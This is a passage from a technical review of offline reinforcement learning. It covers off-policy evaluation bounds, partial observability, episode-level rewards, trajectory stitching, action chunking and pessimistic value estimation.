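Importance sampling might make poor use of whole episodes, so Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, derive efficiency bounds, which limit how accurate any regular estimator can be. Roughly, an estimator is regular if undetectably small changes to the environment don't alter the distribution of its errors. For a large number of episodes $n$, the mean squared error is at least the bound divided by $n$.

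If the next state and reward may depend on the whole history, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[V_1^\pi\big]+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_t+V_{t+1}^\pi\mid\text{history})\big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the product of the action ratios up to step $t$. With a Markov state, $\mu_t$ replaces $\rho_t$, and the variance depends only on the current state and action. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R$, each action ratio is at most $C$, and the occupancy ratio is at most $C'$. The Markov bound is then at most $C'R^2H^2$, and the other is at most $C^HR^2H^2$. Kallus and Uehara also prove that the bound without the Markov property really does grow exponentially if the policies keep differing and the outcomes stay random.

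For the 20-visit example, the formulas give the following numbers. The row for the occupancy ratio assumes that the evaluator knows the ratio exactly.

| Estimator | Assumes a Markov state | Patients for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each whole episode | No | 9.7 billion |
| Weight each reward by the action ratios so far | No | 220 million |
| Best possible | No | 20 million |
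| Weight each reward by the occupancy ratio | Yes | 3,700 |
| Best possible | Yes | 1,500 |

The environment is the same in every row, and it is Markov. An estimator that also works in non-Markov environments still needs at least 20 million patients here. Knowing the behaviour policy's probabilities exactly doesn't lower either bound.

To reach the bounds, Kallus and Uehara combine the ratios with an estimate $\hat Q$ of the target policy's value function, and $\hat V$ derived from it:

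$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\hat\mu_t\,(r_t-\hat Q_t)+\hat\mu_{t-1}\hat V_t\Big],\qquad \hat\mu_0=1.$$

The corrections average to zero if $\hat Q$ is right, whatever the ratios are, and they cancel the errors in $\hat Q$ on average if the ratios are right. When both are slightly wrong, the bias is of the order of the product of the two errors, so each error can shrink as slowly as about $n^{-1/4}$ without affecting the final accuracy for large $n$.

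A companion paper, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019), extends the bounds to discounted processes that never end. If the transition probabilities can change over time, the best possible squared error shrinks as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of trajectories. If they stay the same and the state is Markov, it shrinks as $1/(NT)$, where $T$ is the number of steps in each trajectory. One long trajectory can then be enough if it mixes and the ratio stays bounded. The paper derives this second bound for independent single transitions, and estimates from whole trajectories reach the same accuracy per transition, so in large samples knowing which transitions follow one another does not improve accuracy.

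These results apply to large samples. They don't guarantee that anyone can learn the ratio or the value function from a log of realistic size. Learning them is the hard part in large state spaces, as Jia and colleagues' lower bound shows.

### When the record omits part of the state

Linking the transitions from each episode can show patterns that are not visible when the transitions are separate. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the learner sees the same blank screen at both. At each step, the behaviour policy chooses $L$ or $R$ with equal probability. In one environment the episode gives a reward of 1 if the two actions match, and in another it gives a reward of 1 if they differ.

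In both worlds, the first-step records contain no reward, and the second-step records include a reward half of the time after either action. The separate transitions therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, although always choosing $L$ earns 1 point in the first world and nothing in the second. One complete episode is enough to identify which world produced the data.

Trajectory importance sampling also works here, with a weight of 4 for episodes in which the behaviour policy chose $L$ twice. It doesn't require the hidden state, because its ratios involve only action probabilities. But the behaviour policy must have based its choices on recorded information. If doctors gave the treatment to patients who looked strong and never recorded that they looked strong, the ratios would be wrong.

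One way to restore the Markov property is to treat the whole history as the state. As Kallus and Uehara observe, the occupancy ratio then becomes the product of all the action ratios. Two histories are the same state only if they agree at every step, so nothing is left to average over and the curse of horizon returns.

Better methods exploit the fact that the hidden state may take only a few values, even when there are very many possible histories. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the learner sees observations instead of states. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) studies two conditions for this setting: the recorded histories must lead to sufficiently varied beliefs about the hidden state, and later observations must reveal enough about it. Earlier work had shown that, under these conditions,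 a polynomial number of episodes is enough to estimate a policy's value when both policies respond only to the current observation.

Target policies with memory are harder to evaluate. Zhang and Jiang consider two policies that differ only at the second-to-last step, and only if every earlier action was $L$. One then takes $L$ and earns 1 point, while the other takes $R$ and earns nothing. Many standard methods, including importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, evaluate the target policy only on histories in the log. With 22 steps and a behaviour policy that chooses $L$ or $R$ with equal probability, the history on which the policies differ occurs about once in a million episodes. Yet the environment in this example is known, so the values of both policies could be found by simulation.

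Zhang and Jiang fit a model first. They discard candidate models that violate the condition on later observations, choose the remaining one that makes the recorded episodes most likely, and simulate the target policy in it. They prove that a polynomial number of episodes is enough if the behaviour policy has no memory, or if the current observation alone gives enough information about the hidden state. They left open the case where neither is true, and conjectured that it was intractable.

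Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing After Overwriting*, proved the conjecture. Their environments have at most four states per step and contain a hidden bit:

1. At the first step, an action that keeps the bit sets it to 1 with an average probability of $1/4$ in one environment and $3/4$ in the other.
2. At each later step before the last, the policy can keep the bit or reset it. A reset draws a new bit, in the same way in both environments.
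3. The final reward equals the bit.

The target policy never resets, so its value is $1/4$ or $3/4$, depending on the environment. The behaviour policy keeps the bit with probability $1/4$ at each step, and after one reset the rest of the episode has the same distribution in both environments. Only episodes without a reset help to tell the environments apart, and each episode has probability $4^{-(H-1)}$ of being one. For $H=11$, this is about one in a million. With up to 200,000 episodes, any estimator has an error greater than $1/8$ with probability at least $3/8$ in at least one of the two environments.

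The log looks informative because the behaviour policy has memory. The actions that keep and reset the bit each come in two versions. The policy remembers which version of the reset it used most recently or, if it has not reset since its first action, which version of that action it used. This memory is correlated with the bit and influences which version of the reset the policy picks next. That choice affects the next observation, which therefore carries information about the old bit. This satisfies the condition on later observations, with a coefficient below 245 for every horizon. But the correlation only helps to guess the bit within a given environment, and the evaluator doesn't know which environment is the real one.

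Collecting more episodes of the same kind therefore helps little, but changing what is recorded can help a great deal. Luo and colleagues show that measuring the bit before it can be overwritten removes the exponential growth in the number of episodes needed, if the sensor's error rates are known. If the sensor has an unknown bias, early measurements alone are not enough, but measurements after a reset can calibrate the sensor because the distribution of the new bit is known. With a fixed share of each kind of measurement, the number of episodes needed no longer depends on $H$.

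In some environments, the influence of the past also fades quickly enough to avoid the problem. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) measures coverage by the distance between beliefs, so that histories with similar beliefs can share data. Under smoothness conditions, this avoids the exponential dependence on the horizon or on the length of the policy's memory.

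### One score for the whole episode

Sometimes a log contains complete states but no reward for each step. For example, it may record every visit of a patient but only a total score at the end. Splitting these episodes into individual transitions would leave them with no reward information, unless each transition included its episode's score.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study how to choose a policy from such data. If the aim is still to maximize the sum of the step rewards, each between 0 and 1, and the score equals that sum on average, they show that about

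$$\frac{H^4C^*}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Their method fits a reward function whose sum over each episode matches the score, fits a value function to those rewards, and chooses a policy pessimistically. The reward class must contain the true rewards, and the value class must be Bellman complete for every candidate reward function.

The surprising part is that coverage of single steps is enough, although the scores belong to whole episodes. The explanation is an inequality that first appeared in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) and that later work sharpened. For any function $g$ of the state and action,

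$$\Big(\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h}g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2\le H\,C^\pi\;\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h}g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Let $g$ be the difference between the fitted and the true reward. If the fitted totals are accurate on the log, they are also accurate on average under the target policy. In the 20-visit example, the factor $HC^\pi$ is about 67, whereas the ratio for whole episodes is more than a million. The inequality relies on the error being a sum over steps, so it doesn't hold for an arbitrary function of the episode.

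A matching lower bound shows that the factor $H^4$ is unavoidable. The hard environment has one state per step and two actions, one of which is better by $\Delta$. The score is either 0 or $H$, with probabilities chosen so that its mean is the true total. Its noise is therefore of order $H$, and detecting the effect of one action takes about $H^2/\Delta^2$ episodes. Wrong choices at a fixed share of the steps lower the expected total by about $H\Delta$. Setting this loss equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $\Delta = \varepsilon/H$, and so about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so Ren and Xie attribute one extra factor of $H$ to observing only the total. Much of the difficulty in their example comes from the noisy score. If the totals were exact, a little over $H$ suitably varied episodes would determine every difference between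 actions.

Ren and Xie prove a similar guarantee when the log records only which of two episodes a person preferred. They assume that the probability of preferring an episode is a logistic function of $\gamma$ times the difference in returns. The guarantee has the same leading dependence on $H$ and $C^*$, plus an extra multiplicative factor of $1/\alpha$ that depends on $\gamma$ and $H$. For episodes of 20 steps, this factor is about 4,000 if $\gamma=1/20$ and about a billion if $\gamma=1$. When preferences are strong, the person almost always chooses the better episode, so the choices contain little information about how much better it is. Since the guarantee is an upper bound, the true factor may be smaller.

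### When every step has to succeed

The result is very different if the objective is the product of the step rewards instead of their sum. Suppose each of $H$ steps has two actions, one right and one wrong, and the episode scores 1 only if every action is right. The behaviour policy chooses between the two actions uniformly at random at each step. The state is the step number, so the best policy's concentrability coefficient is 2.

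An episode succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, and almost all recorded scores are therefore 0. Ren and Xie prove that after $n$ episodes, any learner's expected loss is at least

$$\tfrac14\left(1-n\,2^{1-H}\right)$$

for some choice of the right actions. With 20 steps, getting the loss below $1/8$ takes more than 262,000 episodes. If the log had recorded success or failure at each step, one episode would have been enough, because a failure also identifies the other action as right.

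When the score is a sum, each right action raises the average by the same amount whatever happens at the other steps, but when it is a product, a right action makes a difference only if all the others are right too. We could turn the product back into an ordinary sum by adding a flag to the state that records whether any step has failed. The problem would then be a combination lock with a concentrability coefficient of $2^H$, and the flag is missing from the log.

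Ren and Xie identify easier cases with two coefficients. One measures how much of a difference in step rewards survives in the final score:

$$\kappa=\sup_{r\ne r'}\frac{\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\big[(r_h-r_h')^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\big[(R(r)-R(r'))^2\big]},$$

where $R(r)$ is the episode's score under the step rewards $r$. The other, $\chi$, measures how much survives in the targets of a Bellman backup. If both are moderate and the scoring rule has a suitable step-by-step form, a polynomial number of episodes is enough.

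For two reward functions that disagree about the right action at one of 20 steps, the ratio in $\kappa$ is $2^{19}$, or about 520,000. If a wrong action multiplied the score by 0.9 instead of 0, the ratio would be about 7. So the exponential bound depends both on a single mistake reducing the score to 0 and on mistakes being common in the log. If the behaviour policy picked the right action 95% of the time, 36% of the 20-step episodes would succeed, and a learner could simply imitate those.

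### Language models and agents

Ren and Xie note that some training methods for mathematical reasoning effectively use the product rule, since a solution counts as correct only if every step is correct. They cite 2023 experiments by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step worked better than feedback on the final answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* argues that feedback on outcomes is not inherently harder to learn from. The two theoretical papers are compatible because the positive results concern sums, or scoring rules that preserve enough information about the steps. The coin-tossing log is also a poor model of a language model that already solves a fair share of its problems.

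The curse of horizon also affects the evaluation of a language model from another model's log. Each token is an action, and the state is the entire text so far. This state is Markov, but a long text almost never recurs, so the occupancy ratio is again a product over all the tokens. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 per token, the average squared weight for a text of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have responded by using ratios for single tokens, turns or prefixes.

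As *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains, a single-token ratio corrects the choice of each token given the recorded text before it, but that text still comes from the old model. Correcting for this as well requires the product of the ratios, which has high variance. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) accepts this limitation. It evaluates a health coach's decisions one turn at a time and does not claim an unbiased estimate of their long-term value.

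*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids ratios by training a model of the environment on logged trajectories and simulating the new agent in it. This replaces the variance of the weights with the simulator's errors, which can be largest where the new agent takes actions the old agents never tried.

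## How learning methods use single steps and longer sequences

The theorems about whole episodes describe the best any method could do with them. In practice, many methods receive whole episodes but discard the links between steps before learning starts. Others rely on these links so heavily that they can't combine two episodes.

### What goes into a training example

One-step temporal-difference (TD) methods sample transitions from the dataset at random and move the value estimate for each one towards the same target as in fitted Q-iteration, the reward plus the highest estimated value at the next state. They calculate this target without using the rest of the episode. Monte Carlo methods instead use the observed return from that transition to the end of the episode.

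Return-conditioned supervised learning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and the episode's return, without estimating values. The trained policy is then given a high return as input. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, a sequence model from 2021 that also takes the earlier steps of the episode as input. *RvS* (2021) places such methods in a common framework, in which the requested outcome can also be a goal, a state that occurs later in the same episode. The links between transitions are necessary only when the training examples include a later outcome, so plain imitation of the recorded actions would work just as well with separate transitions.

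| Method | What it takes from the log | Links it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | State, action, reward, next state | None |
| $n$-step return | State, action, next $n$ rewards, state $n$ steps later | $n$ steps |
| Action chunk | State, next $h$ actions and rewards, state $h$ steps later | $h$ steps |
| Monte Carlo | State, action, return | To the end of the episode |
| Return-conditioned | State, action, return | To the end of the episode |

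### From A to C

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching C, and its log contains three short episodes:

| Start | First action | Second action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | East, to B | Stop | 0 |
| A | North, to a dead end | Stop | 0 |
| B | East, to C | | 1 |

No episode goes from A to C. A one-step method learns from the third episode that going east from B is worth 1. The target for going east from A is the best value at B, which is 1, while going north is worth 0. The learned policy therefore goes east twice and reaches C, combining steps from different episodes in what researchers call stitching.

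A Monte Carlo method gives going east from A the value 0, because the only episode that did so earned nothing.

A return-conditioned policy learns to go east from B if the requested return is 1 and to stop there if it is 0. At A, it has no example with a return of 1, and if the request is 0, it takes either action with equal probability. The robot would reach C only if someone requested 0 at A, the robot happened to go east, and the person then requested 1 at B. Usually, the rewards already received are subtracted from the request, so it would still be 0 at B and the robot would stop. A Decision Transformer would fail even if the request changed to 1, because no recorded episode that came to B from A earned a point.

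*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that return-conditioned learning can't stitch trajectories in general, even with infinite data.

Now suppose the first episode stops at B′ and the third starts at B″, a metre away. In a table these are unrelated states, so the one-step method also assigns a value of 0 to going east from A. A neural network might give B′ and B″ similar values, and the reward at C could then still affect the estimate at A. But this assumes that nearby states behave alike, which is wrong if there is a wall between them.

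In a large state space, almost all pairs of episodes have no state in common. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path rarely does. They distinguish exact stitching, where the episodes share a state, from generalized stitching, where they don't.

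### When requesting a high return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and each step follows a fixed deterministic rule except with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that, from every starting state, a share of at least $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes earn exactly the requested return. With unlimited data and a suitable request, the learned policy then falls short of the best value by at most

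$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+3\right)H^2.$$

In a deterministic environment the shortfall is zero. With ten steps, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, it is at most 1.3 points. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises the bound to 13, which is too large to be useful because it exceeds the largest possible return.

Randomness matters because a high return can result from luck. Suppose doctors give a drug to 10% of their patients, and 90% of those who take it recover, compared with 10% of the others. Among 100 patients, nine recover with the drug and nine without it. A policy that imitates what the doctors did for the recovered patients therefore gives the drug half of the time, and only 50% of its patients recover, although 90% would if it always gave the drug.

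The method can also need an enormous amount of data even when nothing in the environment is random. In another example from the paper, the learner first chooses between two rooms. The right action earns 1 point per step in the better room and half a point in the worse one, and a wrong action ends the rewards. The behaviour policy picks the right action 10% of the time in the better room and 50% of the time in the worse one. An episode that earns 5 points is more than fifty times as likely to come from the worse room, so requesting 5 points leads the learner to choose that room.

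An episode's return indicates the better room only if it is higher than any return possible in the worse room. With 20 steps, about one episode in ten billion has a return that high. A one-step method needs only one example of the right action in the better room, because the same rule applies at every step.

The experiments support this analysis. In one, a point had to reach a goal in the middle of a plane, and the logged data came from a random walk that tended to drift past the goal. Return-conditioned methods did well when the reward increased gradually towards the goal. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no recorded episode had a positive return, and the learned policies didn't achieve a positive return either.

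On standard benchmarks, one-step methods were usually better, especially in mazes. The Decision Transformer beat them on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, but they did about as well as it did on a version with 5,000 expert episodes.

### New combinations of start and goal

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes stitching as a form of generalization. The example log contains both A and C, but never as the start and goal of the same episode. Going from A to C therefore requires a model trained to reach goals within recorded episodes to handle a start-goal pair it has not seen.

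If a log combines data from several policies, the averaged policy with the same state frequencies can go from one state to another even when none of the original policies ever does. Collecting more data from the original policies won't add trajectories that link those two states.

Ghugare and colleagues found that popular maze datasets used to test stitching already contained most of the test pairs within single episodes. They therefore built new datasets in which each behaviour policy stayed in its own region of the maze, and tested routes between regions. The Decision Transformer and the method from *RvS* performed poorly on these routes. Neither ten times as much data nor more layers helped the Decision Transformer much.

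Their remedy changes the training examples:

1. Sort all the recorded states into groups of nearby states.
2. Take a recorded state, an action and a goal reached later in the same episode.
3. Pick another recorded state from the goal's group, possibly from a different episode.
4. Replace the goal with a state that comes later in that second episode.

In the example, this labels going east from A as a way to reach C. It improved the success rate of both methods on five of the six mazes. However, the grouping needs a sensible measure of distance, because plain geometric distance could group two states on opposite sides of a wall.

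### Benchmarks that require stitching

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated robotics and drawing tasks, made such tests standard. It provides two kinds of log for the same mazes. In the "navigate" logs, a noisy expert travels between random goals across the whole maze. In the "stitch" logs, no episode covers more than four cells, and a learner may have to combine up to eight episodes to reach a test goal. The table gives success rates in the large maze for a moving point and for a four-legged robot called Ant.

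| Method | How it estimates values | Point, navigate | Point, stitch | Ant, navigate | Ant, stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | Doesn't (imitation) | 29% | 7% | 24% | 3% |
| CRL | Monte Carlo | 39% | 0% | 83% | 11% |
| GCIQL | One-step | 34% | 31% | 34% | 7% |
| HIQL | One-step, with subgoals | 58% | 13% | 91% | 67% |

With the point, the Monte Carlo method's success drops to zero while GCIQL's hardly changes, much as the example with A, B and C suggests. But GCIQL also fails with the more complicated robot, so one-step targets aren't enough. HIQL, which first chooses an intermediate state to aim for, does much better with the robot but loses most of its success with the point. Park and colleagues conclude that methods that estimate the best possible values stitch better than those that estimate the behaviour policy's values. The averages support this conclusion, though some individual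 rows don't.

Random outcomes can reverse the ranking. In a maze of the same size with unpredictable teleporters, CRL succeeds 53% of the time with the robot and navigate data, while HIQL succeeds 42% of the time. HIQL doesn't estimate the value of each action separately, so it tends to count lucky outcomes toward the value of the state that preceded them.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues later found that Monte Carlo methods can sometimes stitch too. Their agents moved boxes on a grid and gathered new data throughout training, so the results don't apply directly to learning from a fixed log. In one test, which required exact stitching, the boxes had to go to the diagonally opposite quarter of the grid, although in training they had only had to go to an adjacent one. With one box, a one-step method was nearly perfect, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes,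 the one-step method's success rate also fell to zero. Sometimes it moved one box towards the final quarter too early, which produced an arrangement that had never occurred in training.

In a test of generalized stitching, agents trained on tasks where two boxes needed moving and a third was already in place, then faced tasks where all three needed moving. Most of the Monte Carlo methods did almost as well in this test as in training. A larger value network narrowed the remaining gap for both Monte Carlo and one-step methods, and by more than switching from Monte Carlo to one-step targets did. This test gives weaker evidence of stitching than the diagonal test, because moving a third box is much like moving the other two. The benefit of a larger value network doesn't contradict Ghugare and colleagues' finding that extra layers didn't help, because they studied a policy trained by imitation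 on a fixed dataset.

### Errors over long horizons

With one-step targets, errors can build up as they pass back from state to state. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using a version of the combination lock in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the first position. The data covered every position and action, which ruled out missing data as a cause. They compared one-step Q-learning with a version that added up 64 recorded rewards before using a value estimate.

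As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 positions, the one-step method's success dropped much faster than the other method's. Both methods fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step method's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error increased with distance from the end. Larger networks and different learning rates helped little. If each backup added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error would be about 41 after 4,096 backups and 0.64 after 64.

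The same paper tests whether more data can make up for long horizons. It uses four of the hardest OGBench tasks, with up to a billion transitions each. It simplifies the tasks by using compact state descriptions and leaving out goals that might require generalization beyond the data. None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, and none had any success at rearranging eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters did not solve that task either. With data collected in the same way, the methods could solve versions with fewer objects, which suggests the data were adequate.

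Adding up several recorded rewards, with no other change, improved one of these methods on many of the tasks. SHARSA, proposed by Park and colleagues, also shortens the sequence of decisions. It uses an imitation model to generate possible target states several steps ahead, a value estimate to select the best one, and a second model to choose actions that lead there. Counting a variant that also uses value estimates to choose individual actions, SHARSA was the only method with nontrivial success on all four tasks, but it did not master them all even with a billion transitions.

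### Multi-step returns

An $n$-step return adds up the recorded rewards of $n$ steps before using an estimate:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^n\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+n},a').$$

Using $n$-step returns divides the number of backups by $n$, but it treats the recorded actions after the first as if the learned policy would also take them. In the example with A, B and C, the two-step return for going east from A includes the decision to stop at B, so the target is 0 and the estimates no longer include the route to C. Importance weights could correct for this, but multiplying the ratios brings back high variance.

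Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and each backup adds an error of 0.01. These errors can add up to 10 with one-step backups and 1 with ten-step backups. Ten-step backups also lower the estimate when the behaviour policy does worse than the best actions. If it loses 0.05 points in each ten-step segment, the 100 segments lower the estimate by 5 points. The total error can then reach 6, so ten-step backups are still better. If it loses 0.2 points per segment, the estimate falls by 20 points, and one-step backups are better.

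Tkachuk and colleagues' algorithm keeps this loss small by summing recorded rewards only across states where the choice of action hardly matters.

### Action chunks

Another way to remove this bias is to estimate the value of a whole sequence of $h$ actions, called an action chunk:

$$Q(s_t,a_t,\dots,a_{t+h-1})\leftarrow\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^h Q(s_{t+h},a_{t+h},\dots,a_{t+2h-1}).$$

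The recorded rewards now come from the same actions whose value the learner is estimating. In the example, the chunk "east, stop" correctly gets the value 0, which doesn't determine the value of "east, east". But the learner can stitch chunks together only where one ends and the next begins. The log contains no example of "east, east" from A, so the learner still can't find the route to C without generalizing.

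*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) compares the three kinds of target on 25 robot-arm tasks from OGBench. Each method trains offline first, then continues training with new experience. Best-of-N samples several actions or chunks from an imitation model and takes the one with the highest estimated value. FQL trains a policy to maximize estimated value while staying close to the recorded actions.

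| Method and stage | One-step | Multi-step return | Action chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, offline | 51% | 25% | 52% |
| Best-of-N, after new experience | 63% | 50% | 86% |
| FQL, offline | 37% | 27% | 38% |
| FQL, after new experience | 58% | 57% | 86% |

In offline training, action chunks avoided the drop in performance that came with multi-step returns but were hardly better than single steps. Most of their benefit came after offline training. Li, Zhou and Levine attribute part of it to better exploration, since a robot that commits to several actions pauses less and reaches more varied positions.

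Multi-step returns did worse here on average than single steps, though they often helped in the billion-transition experiments. The two results are compatible because the tasks and data differ. On the hardest task in this comparison, which had four cubes and a dataset of 100 million transitions, the multi-step version of FQL also did better offline, scoring 7% against 0% for the single-step version.

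Chunk length also matters. On tasks with three cubes, performance improved as chunks grew to ten actions. With chunks of 25, the agent learned quickly but ended up worse than with chunks of ten, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. Adding chunks to an existing algorithm doesn't always help. *SEAR* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results from doing so, and develops a chunked version of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied.

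### When the recorded actions react to events

Chunks introduce a bias of their own if the behaviour policy responds to what happens during the chunk. Suppose the doctors in the treatment example treat everyone at the first visit, only patients in poor condition at the second, and no one at the third. In this log, the chunk "treat, wait" occurs only if the first treatment worked, and "treat, treat" only if it failed.

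| First two actions | Average return in the log | True value if the doctor commits to both in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Treat, wait | 12 | 5 |
| Treat, treat | −1 | 6 |

Both estimates are badly wrong and their order is reversed, no matter how many patients the log contains. A one-step method trained on the same log would correctly estimate that treating at the first visit and then following the doctors' rule is worth 5.5.

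Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, work out how large this bias can be. They compare the states in the log after each sequence of actions with the states that would result from repeating the sequence without looking. Suppose that, for every recorded sequence, these distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon_h$ in total variation, that the same is true of data from an optimal policy, and that the log contains that policy's chunks. Then the learned chunk policy falls short of the best value by at most

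$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon_h}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^h)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, five-step chunks and $\varepsilon_h=0.001$, that is about 6 points out of a possible 100. In a deterministic environment, $\varepsilon_h$ is zero because the actions determine the later states. If the distributions agree only on average over the sequences, the learned policy can be very poor, because a rare chunk can look excellent after a lucky outcome.

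Unlike the bias of multi-step returns, the bound doesn't depend on how well the behaviour policy performs. Li, Park and Levine show that chunks do better if the behaviour policy loses more than $3\varepsilon_h/(1-\gamma)$ over each segment. However, they compare the true value of the chunk policy with the multi-step method's own estimate, which may be lower than the true value of the policy that method learns.

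A learner can also use chunks to estimate values without committing to a whole chunk when it acts. In the treatment example, the estimates favour "treat, wait". If the doctor carries out only the first action and then chooses again, patients who are still in poor condition receive treatment at the second visit. This raises the value from 5 to 5.5. The approach doesn't always work, because the first action of an overestimated chunk may be bad.

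The paper's method follows this idea. It estimates the values of long action chunks but trains the policy to produce only a short first part, which it scores by the value of the best way to complete the chunk. On six of the hardest OGBench environments, it did better than all the other methods in the comparison.

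## When a learned policy can be trusted beyond its data

A policy can go outside its data in several ways, some much safer than others. The robot policy successfully went from A to C, although no recorded episode had done so. The policy that left patients untreated at the second visit also departed from the record, but it failed.

### Three ways of leaving the data

- *Untried actions.* The data contain the state but not the action. If the doctors treat every patient in poor condition, the record shows nothing about waiting.
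- *Unvisited states.* The policy reaches a state that the data don't contain at all, such as the last position of a lock that nobody got that far with.
- *New sequences.* The data contain every step but not in this order. When doctors toss a coin at each of 20 visits, a log of 10,000 patients almost certainly contains nobody whom they treated every time, yet it has plenty of records of each condition and action.

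Knowing how steps connect in a trajectory doesn't help with actions that were never tried or states that were never visited. Someone who chooses the distribution from which independent transitions are drawn can include every state-action pair, at the risk of over-coverage. Data logged from a behaviour policy lacks the states and actions that the policy avoids, whether the data is stored as whole episodes or separate transitions.

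Separate transitions can be enough to estimate the value of a new sequence if the recorded state is complete and the learner can generalize correctly between states, but they can't show whether the state is complete. Whole episodes allow a partial check. In the example of the unrecorded chronic illness, if treatment works less well for patients who have already received it than for others in the same recorded condition, the estimated value of treating twice is suspect.

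### Extrapolation error

In tabular Q-learning, a state-action pair missing from the data keeps its initial value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) prove in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of an artificial environment, in which every missing pair ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value. If the doctors treated everyone in poor condition at the second visit and all values start at 0, the entry for waiting stays at 0, and the learned policy still chooses treatment, which is worth 2. If the values start at 20, the entry for waiting stays at 20, so the learned policy waits.

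A neural network estimates the value of a state-action pair missing from the data by generalizing from other pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. Their term also covers errors from having too few records of a random outcome, and from weighting each pair in training by its share of the data instead of by how often the new policy visits it.

These errors can cause trouble even if they average zero. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5 points, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 6.5, which is 1.5 points too high. If this overestimate occurs at each of 20 steps and the learner passes the estimates back without discounting, the estimated value at the start is about 30 points too high. An online learner would try the overrated actions, observe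 lower rewards than it had estimated and correct the estimates, but an offline learner can't do this because it collects no new data.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard deep method on a simulated one-legged robot, using three kinds of data:

- all the transitions from one million steps of another agent's training, with a lot of random noise in its actions;
- the growing log of an agent that was learning at the same time, from the same data;
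- one million transitions from a trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data. With the expert's data, it soon chose actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. Similarly, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods trained on Atari data from a single policy did worse than that policy.

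Fujimoto and colleagues propose training a model that generates actions like the recorded ones and letting the learner choose only among these. They prove that, in a small environment with deterministic transitions, a constraint of this kind yields a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the data. The constraint doesn't fully solve the problem of rarely visited states, where even a familiar action may have only a few records.

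### Choosing by a low estimate

Pessimism is a more general remedy. The learner subtracts a margin of error from each estimate and chooses the action with the highest result. In the flawed record of 1,000 patients, for those in poor condition at the second visit, the estimate for waiting was 10, based on one patient, and the estimate for treatment was 2, based on 699 patients. The targets for either action span 10 points, so a standard 95% margin for an estimate based on $n$ patients is about $12.2/\sqrt n$.

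| Second visit, poor condition | Estimate | Margin | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 12.2 | −2.2 |
| Treat | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The learner now chooses treatment, and the lucky recovery no longer affects its policy. For patients in good condition, with about 150 patients for each action, the low estimates are 15 for treatment and 14 for waiting. Passing the better values back to the first visit gives 5.3 for treating and 2.9 for waiting, before subtracting another margin that is the same for both.

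Jiang and Xie explain why this works with a single choice among actions. Let $R(a)$ be the true average reward, $R^-(a)$ a valid low estimate, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the one with the highest low estimate. Then $R(\hat a)\ge R^-(\hat a)\ge R^-(a^*)$, so

$$R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\le R(a^*)-R^-(a^*).$$

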